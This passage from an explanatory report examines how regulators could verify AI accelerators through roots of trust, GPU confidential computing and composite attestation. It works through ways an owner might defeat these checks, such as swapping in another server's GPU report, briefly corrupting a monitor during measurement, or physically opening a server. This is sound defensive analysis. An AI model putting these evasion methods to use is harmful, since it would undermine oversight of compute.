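Some of Caliptra's design choices suit a cloud company better than a regulator. Both the vendor and the owner sign its firmware, which gives the owner a say over what its chips run. An owner who dislikes a new rule could therefore refuse to sign the update that implements it. The renewable identity protects the owner against anyone who copied the device secret before delivery, but the owner is expected to keep the list of valid identities, so a regulator would need its own list. The threat model covers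 attackers who probe the outside of the package or interfere with its voltage and temperature, but not those who open the package, as an owner trying to evade a rule might.

CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced version 2.1 in October 2025. CHIPS Alliance (2026) scheduled a talk for October 2026 on version 2.2, which adds a USB connection for loading firmware.

Finding out which chips contain Caliptra is much harder. In its announcement, Microsoft cites "broad adoption" but names no products. Google described plans to Dark Reading, saying it was integrating Caliptra into its own chips and working with suppliers of CPUs, GPUs and other parts to include it. AMD (2026) lists secure boot and hardware protections among the features of its new MI400 accelerators but doesn't mention Caliptra, so the announcement leaves unclear whether they contain it. The clearest examples are chips that manage servers.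 Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its control chips, and the *AST2700 Enablement Guide*, a tutorial, describes an ASPEED management controller that includes it. A regulator shouldn't assume that an AI accelerator contains Caliptra because its maker helped to found the project.

That caution applies to NVIDIA, whose H100 uses the proprietary root of trust that Ansari describes. Like Caliptra, this root of trust supports secure boot and attestation. The main difference for a regulator is that outside engineers can read Caliptra's source code and look for mistakes, while for a proprietary design they depend much more on what the vendor discloses. Even with public code, someone still has to establish that the factory built the published design into a particular die.

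### Why the order of measurement matters

DICE and Caliptra both measure from the bottom up, which engineers have long thought is the right order. Measurement can't prevent corruption, but *Principles of Layered Attestation* (Rowe, 2016) proves what an adversary would have to do to escape detection when measurements follow this order.

For a program t, let D¹(t) be the set of programs that measure t, together with everything those programs need to run properly. The set includes these dependencies because even an intact virus checker may miss malware if the operating system hides it. Let D²(t) be the corresponding set for the members of D¹(t). Rowe calls a measurement of t "well-supported" if every member of D¹(t) has already been measured, or if the root of trust measures t directly.

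Now suppose that a program other than the root takes a well-supported measurement of t, that no measurement in the system finds anything wrong, and that t is in fact corrupted. Then the adversary must have done at least one of two things:

- corrupted a member of D¹(t) *recently*, meaning after something measured it and before the measurement of t;
- corrupted a member of D²(t), *deeper* in the system, at some time before the measurement of t.

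The proof assumes that the root is sound and that no program depends on itself, even indirectly. It also assumes that an uncorrupted measurer, running in uncorrupted surroundings, always correctly determines whether a program is corrupted. Rowe acknowledges that this is optimistic. A hash can make a harmless change look like corruption, and a check that examines only part of a running program can miss real corruption. The verifier also has to know both the results and the order of the measurements.

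For example, an accelerator might run firmware F, a monitor M, and a logger L that records training activity. The root measures F, F measures M, and M measures L. If nothing else on the chip can interfere, D¹(L) contains only M, and D²(L) contains only F.

The root hashes F when the chip starts on June 1. In July the owner alters L so that it omits a forbidden training run. At noon on September 1 the verifier sends a nonce. F checks M one second later, and M checks L one second after that. All the results look good.

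M's check of L gave the wrong result, so M must have been corrupted by two seconds past noon. In the recent case, M was still sound when F checked it, and the owner corrupted it within a single second. In the deep case, M was already corrupted when F checked it, so F's check also gave the wrong result and F must have been corrupted too. Since the root found F sound on June 1, the owner must have corrupted F at some point in the following three months.

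Reversing the last two checks makes cheating easier. If M checks L before F checks M, the owner can corrupt M at leisure, have M approve the altered logger, and restore M in the second before F checks it, all without touching F. The restoration still has to be quick, but Rowe suggests that repairing a program may be easier than corrupting it.

The window is only one second long because F and M took their measurements after the nonce arrived. The verifier can keep such windows short by rejecting late replies. This doesn't work if a chip measures its programs only at start-up. Its measurements then date from the last restart, which could be months ago, and the owner has had the chip the whole time.

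The theorem identifies what the adversary must corrupt, but not how difficult that is. Designers usually give deeper programs more protection against attacks by other software, but an owner with a laboratory might find a deep component no harder to reach than a shallow one.

The verifier also needs trustworthy evidence of the order. Rowe studied Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), small security processors that store running hashes much as Caliptra does. If every program can add to the same register, a corrupted upper program can add entries that appear to come from the programs below it. Rowe proposes restricting which programs can write to each register. Similarly, in Caliptra, only the read-only start-up code can write to the registers for the first firmware, and only the first firmware can write to those for the runtime firmware.

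Rowe also assumes that nobody can forge the TPM's signature. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* describes a 2026 flaw in widely shared TPM code that could let a local attacker with high privileges falsify attestation keys. AMD recommended firmware updates. If an attacker falsified a key this way, the verifier would have no good reason to believe the report, even if the measurements were accurate and in the right order.

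### What a valid report leaves open

Approved firmware may have flaws. When engineers discover one, every earlier report from that version remains valid, even though an attacker may have been exploiting the flaw for months. The regulator can remove the version from the approved list, but has to decide how long owners get to update and what to do about the work their chips did in the meantime.

A start-up hash also does not show that the firmware is still unmodified. *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass* (2026), which the vulnerability database OSV published in August, describes a flaw in versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 of Caliptra's read-only start-up code. In subsystem mode, firmware could change after Caliptra had checked it but before Caliptra finished loading it, and Caliptra would still report the hash of the version it had checked. The flaw was not easy to exploit, because an attacker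 first had to compromise another controller on the same chip. But a verifier might have hoped to learn from Caliptra's report whether that controller was sound.

The project has corrected the source code, but the fix only helps chips that haven't been manufactured yet, because code in read-only memory can't be replaced. Makers of finished chips would have to protect the firmware some other way while it loads, and a regulator would have to decide whether to keep accepting those chips' reports.

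Finally, a firmware hash does not reveal the workload, because accelerator firmware is general-purpose and customers' programs and data arrive after it has started. To learn what a chip computed, a regulator would need firmware that records it, or a protected environment that also covers the CPU sending the work. Without those, a chip in an unlicensed training run and a chip forecasting the weather could return the same firmware hashes with valid signatures.

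## How is a protected environment extended from the CPU to the GPU?

To learn which program an accelerator ran, a regulator also needs evidence from the CPU, because the CPU sends the accelerator its work. Server CPUs from Intel and AMD can already protect a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running on a physical server. The protected version is called a confidential virtual machine (CVM). Intel's technology for this is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and the current version of AMD's is SEV-SNP. The CPU encrypts the CVM's memory with a key unavailable to the hypervisor, the host software that creates and runs virtual machines. The CPU can also sign a measurement of the software the CVM loaded at launch.

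This protection covers only the CPU and the memory it encrypts. A GPU is a separate device connected over PCI Express (PCIe), and the CPU treats all such devices as untrusted by default. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that this matters less for a disk or a network card, because software in the CVM can encrypt data before handing it over, and the device can store or forward the data without reading it. A GPU has to read the data to compute with it, so the CVM's software needs a reason to trust the GPU, and the data needs protection on the way there.

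Academic researchers proposed protected environments for GPUs before any were available commercially. Graviton (2018) proposed changing the part of the GPU that receives commands, but its designers could test the idea only by emulation because NVIDIA's hardware was proprietary. NVIDIA introduced the first commercial protected environment for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

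### Encrypted copies through shared memory

A CVM can divide its memory into a private part and a part that it shares with the host. The H100 can reach only the shared part. To send data to the GPU, software in the CVM encrypts the data and puts it in the shared part. The GPU then fetches the data and decrypts it in its own protected memory. Results return the same way. Engineers call the shared area a staging buffer or bounce buffer.

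Both ends need the same key. NVIDIA's driver, the software in the CVM that controls the GPU, sets one up through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices and opening encrypted sessions with them. The central step is a Diffie–Hellman exchange. In its simplest form, both sides know a large prime number p and another number g. The driver picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, the remainder when gᵃ is divided by p. The GPU picks a secret number b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each side can then compute

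K = gᵃᵇ mod p.

With p = 23, g = 5, a = 6 and b = 15, the driver sends 8, the GPU sends 19, and both compute K = 2. Anyone could find K here by trial and error, but nobody knows a practical way to find it from the two messages when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

The hypervisor could still intercept traffic by completing one key exchange with the driver and another with the GPU, then passing messages between them. SPDM prevents this by having the GPU authenticate itself with a certified key during the exchange. The driver and an H100 derive 44 separate keys from the shared secret, 32 of them for the engines that copy data.

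The whole set-up runs roughly as follows:

1. An administrator of the host turns on the GPU's confidential mode and resets the GPU.
2. The GPU checks the signatures on its firmware and blocks the host from its protected memory and most of its control registers.
3. The driver in the CVM opens an SPDM session with the GPU.
4. A verifier program in the CVM checks the GPU's certificates and compares its measurements with reference values from NVIDIA.
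5. If the checks pass, the tenant can mark the GPU as ready and send it work.

The key that signs the GPU's report depends on a secret fused into the chip and on measurements of its firmware, much as in DICE. The verifier also checks with an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates has been revoked.

Once work begins, each encrypted message carries a tag that lets the receiver detect any alteration. Each side also keeps a message counter and uses it in the encryption. If the host records message 7 and resends it when the GPU expects message 8, the tag check fails.

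This arrangement protects a tenant's data only if the CPU and its security firmware, and the GPU and its firmware, are sound. The tenant also depends on NVIDIA's certificates and reference values, and on the privileged software inside the CVM, including NVIDIA's driver. The protection holds even if an attacker controls the hypervisor, the host's operating system, the PCIe connection and the staging buffer. It also holds if the attacker controls the BMC, which in confidential mode can read little more than the GPU's health.

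The GPU's protection depends on the CPU's. According to Gu and colleagues, an attacker who compromises the CVM also undermines the GPU's protection, because the CVM holds the data before the GPU receives it and has full authority to configure the GPU. A flaw in Intel's or AMD's technology can therefore defeat the protection of an NVIDIA chip that works as designed.

### What outsiders know about NVIDIA's design

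NVIDIA has published white papers, its attestation tools and the source code of one part of its driver, but not the GPU's firmware or the main parts of CUDA, the software through which programs use its GPUs. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct the design from patents, talks and the traffic between the open and closed parts. They could not determine which of two security processors produces the attestation report, because NVIDIA named one in a talk and the other in its patents. They think this doesn't affect security, since a tenant has to trust both.

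They also read all 4.2 million addresses in an H100's register space to test how well the GPU blocks access from its host. In normal mode, about 8 percent returned a nonzero value. In confidential mode, only 1,042 (0.02 percent) did. No public document explains what all of those registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether the remaining access is harmless.

The team then examined six paths that data takes between the CVM and the GPU. NVIDIA's software encrypted most commands and bulk data, but left some timing behavior and coordination data exposed. A hostile host could use these to infer what the GPU was doing and, in some cases, interfere with it. The team reported its findings to NVIDIA and recommended protecting the exposed data.

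The researchers could not reach a verdict on CUDA itself, which carries the tenant's programs and data, because the relevant code is closed. They call their explanation of how it should work "reasoned speculation". A regulator who relied on this path would have to trust NVIDIA or negotiate access to the code.

### Direct access to private memory

The second remedy lets an approved GPU read and write the CVM's private memory directly, with no staging buffer. It needs protection for the PCIe connection and a procedure for admitting the device.

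The standard for protecting the connection, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), has hardware at both ends encrypt the traffic and detect tampering. One version, Link IDE, protects each hop separately, so a PCIe switch between the CPU and the GPU can read the traffic. The other, Selective IDE, encrypts from end to end. Intel (2025) chose Selective IDE for TDX Connect, its extension of TDX to devices, so that tenants would not have to trust the switches.

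A GPU is admitted to the CPU's protected environment through the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), which relies on one security manager in the device and another on the CPU side. In AMD's version, SEV-TIO, the CPU-side manager is firmware on a separate security processor. In Intel's, it is mainly a software module that runs in a protected mode of the CPU. The two managers communicate over SPDM. According to AMD (2023), the host's software carries their messages but can't read them or alter them undetected.

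The device then goes through a fixed sequence of states:

1. In the *unlocked* state, the hypervisor can configure the device freely, but the device can't reach any private memory.
2. The hypervisor asks the CPU's security manager to have the device *locked*. From then on, any change to security settings either fails or puts the device in an *error* state.
3. Software in the CVM examines the device's certificates, its firmware measurements and a report on its configuration.
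4. If that software accepts the device, the security manager switches it to the *run* state, and it can use the private memory that the CVM has opened to it.

The device must be locked before the CVM examines it, because otherwise the hypervisor could change the configuration between the examination and the first use. The 2026 flaw in Caliptra was also a gap between checking and use. The configuration report is needed because even a genuine device with good firmware is unsafe if the hypervisor has connected some of its controls to the wrong addresses.

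| | Staging buffers | Direct access |
|---|---|---|
| Who encrypts PCIe traffic | The driver in the CVM and the GPU | Hardware in the CPU and the GPU |
| Memory the GPU can reach | Shared memory only | Private memory that the CVM opens to it |
| Trusted on the CPU side | CPU, its security firmware, software in the CVM | The same, plus the CPU's IDE hardware and the security manager's device functions |
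| Trusted on the GPU side | GPU hardware and firmware | The same, including its TDISP security manager |
| Outside the boundary | Hypervisor, host system, PCIe switches, staging buffer | Hypervisor, host system, PCIe switches if IDE runs end to end |

Direct access removes copying and much complicated software, but it lets a compromised GPU do more damage. With staging buffers, a GPU with malicious firmware can steal or corrupt whatever the CVM sends it. With direct access, it can also attack any private memory that the CVM has opened to it. The GPU's guarantee already depended on the CPU, and direct access makes the CPU's guarantee depend on the GPU too. This need not be circular if the CPU's security manager starts in a sound state and checks the GPU before admitting it.

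Software support for direct access was still incomplete in 2026. *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication* (Williams, 2025), submitted to Linux in December 2025, contained the first support for link encryption there, but it covered only AMD's version and included only a skeleton of TDISP. *PCI/TSM* (Kardashevskiy, 2026) followed in February with code for the locking and acceptance steps, leaving direct memory access and full device attestation to later phases. Gu and colleagues note that version 590 of NVIDIA's driver supported only staging buffers, even on the newer Blackwell chips.

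The August primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) says that current AMD processors allow direct access if the platform, the device and the guest software all support it. Otherwise the CVM uses staging buffers. AMD's attestation report shows whether the platform has the feature, so a verifier can at least tell when it is absent. A regulator who asks for "confidential computing" on NVIDIA hardware today should expect staging buffers unless the owner shows otherwise.

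### Links between GPUs

Neither remedy protects the data that GPUs constantly exchange when several of them train or run one model. Within a server, NVIDIA's GPUs exchange this data over NVLink, which is faster than PCIe.

For Hopper, NVIDIA offers a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches between them to a single CVM. The verifier checks the switches as well as the GPUs. But *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) confirms that NVLink traffic stays unencrypted in this mode. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA left out the encryption for speed. Anyone able to tap the links or switches might read or alter the data, so the guarantee also depends on nobody having interfered with that hardware.

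Blackwell GPUs have hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic, and a CVM can include up to eight of these GPUs. NVIDIA's next platform, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protected environment to a rack. VentureBeat reports that the platform encrypts every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, including NVLink.

When a training run uses thousands of chips, its data still travels between racks over an ordinary network. To protect the whole cluster rather than just the individual servers, the software in each CVM would have to encrypt that traffic itself and check that the machine at the other end was also an approved CVM.

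### What the protection costs

A regulator who required confidential mode would reduce GPU output for every honest owner. Published measurements of the loss range from almost nothing to well over a third.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured losses of 4 to 8 percent when running language models on the H100, and the losses shrank as the workload grew. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found losses of about 18 and 21 percent for two models on the same type of chip. The most detailed results come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* by Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this market. They compared the two modes on a single server with eight B200s and Intel TDX, changing nothing else. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow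 You Down* reports the company's own tests of the newer B300.

| Study | Hardware | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Running language models | 4–8% |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | One H100 | Running Mistral-7B | 17.7% |
| The same | One H100 | Running Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21.1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Running Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% |
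| The same | One B200 | Running Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| The same | Eight B200s | Running MiniMax-M2.7, tuned | About 3% |
| The same | Eight B200s | Training two in-house models | 10–13% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Running Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0–7.5% |

NVIDIA's headline figure is 98 percent of normal performance, but only two of its fourteen test settings lost 2 percent or less.

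Asad and Grunseid's work helps to explain the wide range. Encryption barely affects the GPU's arithmetic. Much of the cost comes from the CPU's instructions to the GPU, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. If software sends n instructions for each step of a model's output, the added time per step is roughly

n × 12 μs.

In one test, a 9-billion-parameter model answered eight requests at once, and the software sent about 185 instructions per step. This added about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5, so output fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens (word fragments) per second. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of instructions and sending it as one. In a synthetic test, doing so cut the slowdown from 141 percent to 4 percent.

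Standard software also lost time because confidential mode forced the GPU to wait while each step's results were copied back to the CPU. Patches that stopped this copying from blocking the GPU removed nearly all of the loss on a single GPU.

The measurements are easy to get wrong. In an early run, Asad and Grunseid measured a 16 percent loss on a workload that really lost 2 percent, because earlier programs had left the GPU in an odd state. The two H100 studies may disagree partly because they used different software and workloads, so I would not treat any single percentage as the overhead of confidential computing.

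The slowdown in training is harder to reduce because it comes from encrypting traffic between GPUs. NVLink encryption reduced bandwidth by 11 to 18 percent, depending on the transfer method, and small messages took about four times as long. A loss of 10 to 13 percent would add three to four and a half days to a thirty-day training run. Asad and Grunseid measured training only within one server, and a large run would also have to protect traffic between servers. Direct access to private memory could speed up transfers between the CPU and the GPU, but it would not remove the slowdown from NVLink encryption.

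The slower transfers would have little effect on some governance mechanisms. Shavit's scheme, for example, occasionally copies a neural network from a chip's memory to the CPU for storage. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted transfers at about 10 gigabytes per second in one test and 3.5 in another. At those speeds, copying all 183 gigabytes of a B200's usable memory would take between 18 and 52 seconds, a negligible delay if it happens once every ten days.

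### A tool for tenants

NVIDIA's technology protects the tenant from the host. The first two goals that Nertney and Mandakolathur list for it are to keep the host from reading the tenant's code and data, and from altering them. The tenant's software decides whether the GPU is trustworthy, and under TDISP the CVM likewise chooses whether to accept a device.

A regulator has to consider that the tenant may be breaking the rules, perhaps with the host's help. Often the tenant and host are the same company, as when a developer trains models in its own data center. A barrier between the two gives an outsider no assurance if the developer chooses what runs on both sides.

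The technology could still help if the CVM contained something that neither party controlled. A regulator might approve a software image that includes a logging program, and the CPU's signed measurement would show that the CVM had loaded that image. The image would also have to stop the tenant from changing the logger afterwards, which ordinary cloud images don't do, because tenants expect to administer their own machines. AMD's design has several privilege levels inside a CVM, so the logger could in principle run at a higher level than the tenant's operating system.

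The logger would also need to be able to record the relevant activity. Gu and colleagues found that CUDA's closed software handles most data movement and program launches, and that these aren't visible from the open part of the driver. A logger in the open part could therefore miss the operations a regulator wanted to count. NVIDIA could help by supplying a logging interface or putting the logger in the GPU's firmware, where the tenant would have less control over it.

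Even a perfect logger inside a CVM records only the work done inside that CVM. Confidential mode is optional, and the host's administrator can turn it off. An owner could run a licensed workload in confidential mode on Monday, reset the GPU, and run an unlicensed one in normal mode on Tuesday. Monday's evidence would still be valid, but it would not show Tuesday's workload. To rule this out, the regulator would need either firmware that prevents the GPU from running outside an approved environment or a continuous record of how the chip was used.

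Confidential mode can also make a regulator's job harder. It disables the GPU's performance counters, which measure activity inside the chip, because they might reveal a tenant's secrets. It also hides a customer's work from the cloud company, so if cloud companies are expected to notice when customers train dangerous models, they will find this harder with a customer in a CVM than with one in an ordinary virtual machine. Outside signals such as power draw remain available. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode left energy use unchanged or slightly lower, but a GPU that waits more for data may have a different power pattern, so monitoring software trained on ordinary GPUs might need new tests.

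### When the owner can open the server

Research published in 2025 showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the memory protection of current server TEEs, and so undermine GPU attestation that relies on them.

The vendors say they don't promise to stop such attacks. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA aims to stop "basic physical attacks", such as eavesdropping devices on the PCIe or memory connections, but not "sophisticated physical attacks". They don't say how much skill or money separates the two. Gu and colleagues describe a similar limit for the CPU and GPU technologies together, and their example of an excluded attack is opening a chip's package to probe its insides.

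Excluding these attacks is defensible for a cloud service, whose customers can leave if they stop trusting it. But when the owner is the adversary, these attacks include some of the most important.

The exclusion also affects who has to respond when an attack succeeds. False evidence from a server that its owner has opened doesn't violate the product's specification, so the vendor may see no reason to redesign the product or withdraw the affected certificates. A law or contract that relies on this evidence would need to assign those duties in advance.

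The CPU side is probably easier to attack than the GPU. Server memory usually sits in removable modules on the circuit board, while an H100's memory is inside the same package as the GPU. Gu and colleagues judge that probing a modern GPU package is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. An owner who can defeat the CPU's protection may not need to attack the GPU.

If an owner defeats the CPU's protection but not the GPU's, the regulator can still verify some claims but not others. The GPU can still sign a fresh challenge from a remote verifier with its own key, so evidence about its identity and firmware remains reliable. But the regulator can no longer tell whether the approved software image was sending the GPU its work, because the only evidence for that came from the CPU. A log written inside the CVM becomes unreliable for the same reason.

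A regulator who needs the stronger claim has to get the missing assurance from another layer. Inspectors could seal server cases and look for tampering, or the rules could require sensitive training to take place in a building the developer doesn't control. Both measures provide the physical protection that the cryptography depends on.

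## How should a verifier judge evidence from a server with many components?

A regulator who requests evidence of what an AI server is running may receive a dozen or more reports, each signed with a different key. The CPU signs a measurement of the confidential virtual machine (CVM), while each GPU and each switch connecting the GPUs signs measurements of its own firmware. Even if every report is accurate, the regulator can still draw the wrong conclusion about the server, because a valid report from one component doesn't show which machine the other reports came from.

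### How many parts should answer?

NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* for its multi-GPU verification software assumes a server with eight GPUs and four NVLink switches. Such a server typically also has two CPUs and a BMC, which makes 15 parts whose firmware matters. Network cards would raise the total, and some can also attest, including NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 and BlueField-3, the latter a network card with its own processor (NVIDIA, 2026).

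The verifier won't necessarily receive 15 reports. In July 2026, engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA proposed a common format for results from a server with Intel CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs. Their proposal, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), defines one entry for the CPU platform, one for the software in the CVM and one for each GPU, but none for the switches or the BMC. The engineers assume instead that GPUs never share confidential data over NVLink. That assumption may be acceptable if each GPU runs a separate small model, but it rules out training one large model across all eight GPUs.

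Racks are harder to verify. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, so at least 108 parts should provide evidence, not counting switches and network cards. Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at NVIDIA, told a conference in June that attesting all these devices as one system is a challenge. They also named an open problem that matters a great deal to a regulator: how to bind separate components together so that nobody can relay or substitute evidence.

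### The lead attester and the route to the regulator

In the IETF's terms, each GPU is a layered attester and the whole server is a composite attester. The lead attester passes the other components' evidence to the verifier and produces the evidence about how the components fit together. In a confidential server, software in the CVM is often the lead attester.

The lead attester could also appraise the other components and send the regulator only its verdicts. That saves work, but the regulator would then depend on software in the owner's building and would never see the evidence behind the verdicts. A regulator should ask for the original signed evidence.

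*Taxonomy of Composite Attesters* (Richardson, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a verifier that examines a single component, called "le petit", from one that examines how the components are arranged, called "le grand". The paper compares the second job to checking a car, where four sound wheels are fine, three are not, and a fifth is acceptable if it is in the holder for the spare. A tenant mainly worries about missing or faulty components, but a regulator also has to worry about extra ones, since an unreported GPU can train models too.

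The verifier's result can reach the regulator by two routes. In the "passport" model, the owner's server sends its evidence to a verifier, gets back a signed result and shows it to the regulator. In the "background-check" model, the server sends its evidence to the regulator, which forwards it to a verifier and gets the result directly.

Passports are convenient because one result can serve several relying parties. They also let the owner choose when to ask for a result and which results to show. The sample token from Kostal and colleagues is valid for eight hours, so if the owner replaced a GPU ten minutes after the check, the old result would remain usable for almost all of that time. In their model, Kostal and colleagues assume that the platform blocks such changes. A background check suits a regulator better because the regulator chooses the verifier and the time of the check, and can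 keep the evidence in case someone later discovers a flaw. However, the regulator also sees more detail about the owner's machines.

### Formats for evidence and for expected values

A verifier can't appraise 15 kinds of report efficiently if every manufacturer invents its own format. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025), published on the IETF's standards track in April, defines a standard way to package signed claims about a device. A token can contain submodules, so a router's token might have one for each network card, and a server's might have one for each GPU. But EAT is a framework, so someone still has to define which claims a GPU's token must contain. Kostal and colleagues are trying to do this for one combination of hardware.

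The verifier also needs reference values to compare the evidence against. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format called CoRIM, in which each supplier signs the reference values for the parts it knows best. Version 12, published on November 1, 2026, had reached the working group's last call, when members raise final objections, but was not yet a standard. At least one open verifier project, Veraison, already implements CoRIM.

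Besides listing hashes, CoRIM lets a company that assembles servers sign a statement that certain components belong to one system. It also lets a supplier declare that one component depends on another. The verifier must then find the second component trustworthy before it finishes judging the first.

Birkholz and colleagues forbid loops in these declarations, which rules out the circular trust between an accelerator and a management controller described earlier. When a GPU has direct access to a CVM's private memory, the CPU's guarantee and the GPU's guarantee depend on each other. The ban also means CoRIM can't record both dependencies between the same two items, so the supplier would have to divide the CPU side into smaller parts. For example, the GPU might depend on the CPU's security manager, and the CVM might depend on both.

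### Fifteen valid signatures and a false claim

Suppose a regulator asks whether server A consists of 15 components running approved firmware. The GPU in slot 5 is running firmware that omits the required activity log, so the owner answers for that slot with a report from a compliant GPU in server B. The verifier receives 15 reports. Each has a valid signature, a certificate that leads back to the right manufacturer and a hash on the approved list, even though one of server A's components is running unapproved firmware.

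Each report is sound on its own, but evidence that a device is genuine and healthy doesn't show that it is the device in question. The IETF describes a similar mistake in office networks, where a company that admits every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer will admit laptops it doesn't own.

Sending the same nonce to all 15 components exposes a report that the owner saved last week, but it doesn't show that the components share a server, because the GPU in server B can sign today's nonce as easily as the one in slot 5. Intel's documentation for its Trust Authority service (2026) shows a sample result in which two GPUs return the same nonce, which would establish only that both answered the same challenge.

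The lead attester's signature over the whole collection shows only that nobody changed the collection after it was signed. If the lead attester accepted the report from server B without checking where it came from, the signature does not reveal the mistake. Richardson and colleagues warn that a component that signs another's evidence without verifying it can become a "signing fool".

Tying the evidence to session keys works better. When the CVM opens an encrypted session with a GPU, both sides can include a hash of the session's set-up messages in their signed evidence. Intel's CPU report has 64 bytes for custom data such as this hash. If the two hashes match, the GPU that attested is the one that can decrypt the CVM's data. The altered GPU in slot 5 could not do the CVM's work under the other GPU's identity, because it would lack the session key.

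That is usually all a tenant wants to know. A regulator needs to know more, because the session evidence would still be accurate if the owner gave the CVM a real session with the GPU in server B and used the GPU in slot 5 for unlogged work outside the CVM.

A signed inventory is another way to address this. The company that assembled server A signs a list of its components, and the verifier rejects any report from a device that isn't on the list. The list must identify individual devices, because the substitute would pass if the list specified only "eight B200s". A replacement GPU needs a new entry after a repair, and if the owner's technicians can sign new entries, they can also add the GPU from server B. A listed GPU would also still pass after the owner moved it to another server, because the inventory only records which components were in server A when it was assembled or repaired.

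Topology reports can show how the parts are connected now. NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes how its multi-GPU verifier works:

1. It counts the GPUs and switches and checks that each is in the right mode.
2. It collects and appraises evidence from the GPUs.
3. If they pass, it does the same for the switches.
4. It checks that the devices are connected in the expected configuration.
5. It marks the GPUs as ready for use.

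If server A's switches reliably identify the GPUs at the other end of their links, the fourth step would reveal that the substitute isn't among them. Reliable identification depends on the switches' firmware and on a secure way for a switch to recognize a GPU. Whether the result can be trusted also depends on who runs the check. NVIDIA's tool runs on the server and can load evidence from a file that the user supplies. That is fine for a tenant checking its own machine, but a regulator would have to repeat the appraisal on a computer it controls.

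| Check | Does it expose the GPU from server B? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures and hashes | No | Each chip's key, the approved list |
| Shared nonce | No, only old reports | A fresh random number |
| Lead attester's signature | Only if it checks where each report came from | The lead attester's software |
| Session key in the evidence | Yes, if slot 5 is meant to do the CVM's work | CPU protection, software in the CVM |
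| Signed inventory | Yes, unless server A's list includes that GPU | Whoever signs and updates the list |
| Topology report | Yes, if switches can identify GPUs reliably | Switch firmware |

Session keys link the GPUs to the CVM, topology reports link the GPUs to the switches, and the inventory lists which GPUs and switches should be in the server. None of the three links the BMC to the other components or shows which building the server is in.

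The format from Kostal and colleagues has an optional field that states whether all the components are provably bound to one another: "true", "false" or "unknown". A regulator should treat "unknown" as a failure and ask which check supports a "true", because a verifier could enter "true" after matching session keys or after only comparing nonces.

### Writing down who checks what

Adding checks raises the question of who performs each one and in what order. Copland, a small formal language that Rowe helped to design, lets a verifier specify this exactly. It has a few main operations, shown here in simplified notation:

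- @p [C] asks the place named p to carry out the procedure C.
- C → D carries out C and passes the resulting evidence to D.
- C < D carries out C before D.
- C ~ D carries out C and D in either order, or at the same time.
- ! signs the evidence collected so far.

Let R be the server's root of trust, L the program that collects evidence from the GPUs, and G0 to G7 the GPUs. A verifier could request

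@server [ ( R measures L < ( L measures G0 ~ … ~ L measures G7 ) ) → ! ]

The server's root of trust first measures L. L then checks the eight GPUs in any order, since no GPU's check relies on another's. Finally, the server signs the combined evidence.

Changing "<" to "~" would weaken the procedure considerably. R could then measure L after L had finished its work, which is the order-of-measurement problem that Rowe analyzed for a single chip. This problem would be easy to miss in a written instruction such as "measure L and the GPUs". Because each Copland expression has a precise meaning, an analyst can work out every order of events it allows and look for any that create this problem.

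However, the language can't bind a name in the request, such as "G5", to a physical device. The verifier still needs session keys, an inventory or a topology report to show that the device answering as "G5" is the GPU in slot 5 of server A.

### What should count as a pass?

The IETF separates the verifier's policy for judging evidence from the relying party's policy for acting on the result. For a regulator, the first might specify which firmware versions are acceptable, and the second might determine whether an owner with three servers that fail verification gets a phone call or loses its license.

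Kostal and colleagues chose a rule under which a relying party releases its secrets only if every component passes and all are bound together. This makes sense when the purpose is to protect secrets, because one compromised component may be enough to leak them.

Large fleets always have some broken hardware, so a regulator may want to tolerate some failures. How many it should tolerate depends on the claim being verified. Suppose an owner has 10,000 eight-GPU servers and the regulator lets one GPU per server fail. The owner could then keep 10,000 GPUs outside the rules without violating the policy. In the earlier example based on Shavit's scheme, about 3,800 H100s were enough to do the forbidden part of a training run in thirty days. Training on GPUs scattered over 10,000 servers would be slower, since they would have to communicate over the ordinary network, but the allowance is still far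 too generous. A limit on failures across the whole fleet, combined with a deadline for repairing or removing each failed GPU, would give an honest owner some room without creating a large reserve of GPUs outside the rules.

The rule that everything must pass also doesn't define passing. In Kostal and colleagues' sample token, the overall result is "affirming", which means a pass. But the CPU platform's status is "OutOfDate", with two Intel security advisories attached, and two sets of GPU measurements, including one for firmware, had no matching reference values. The GPU is also listed as a Hopper chip in one field and a Blackwell chip in another. A regulator who read only the overall result would miss all of this. The sample is an illustration, not a record of a real server, and the conflicting GPU names are presumably a mistake.

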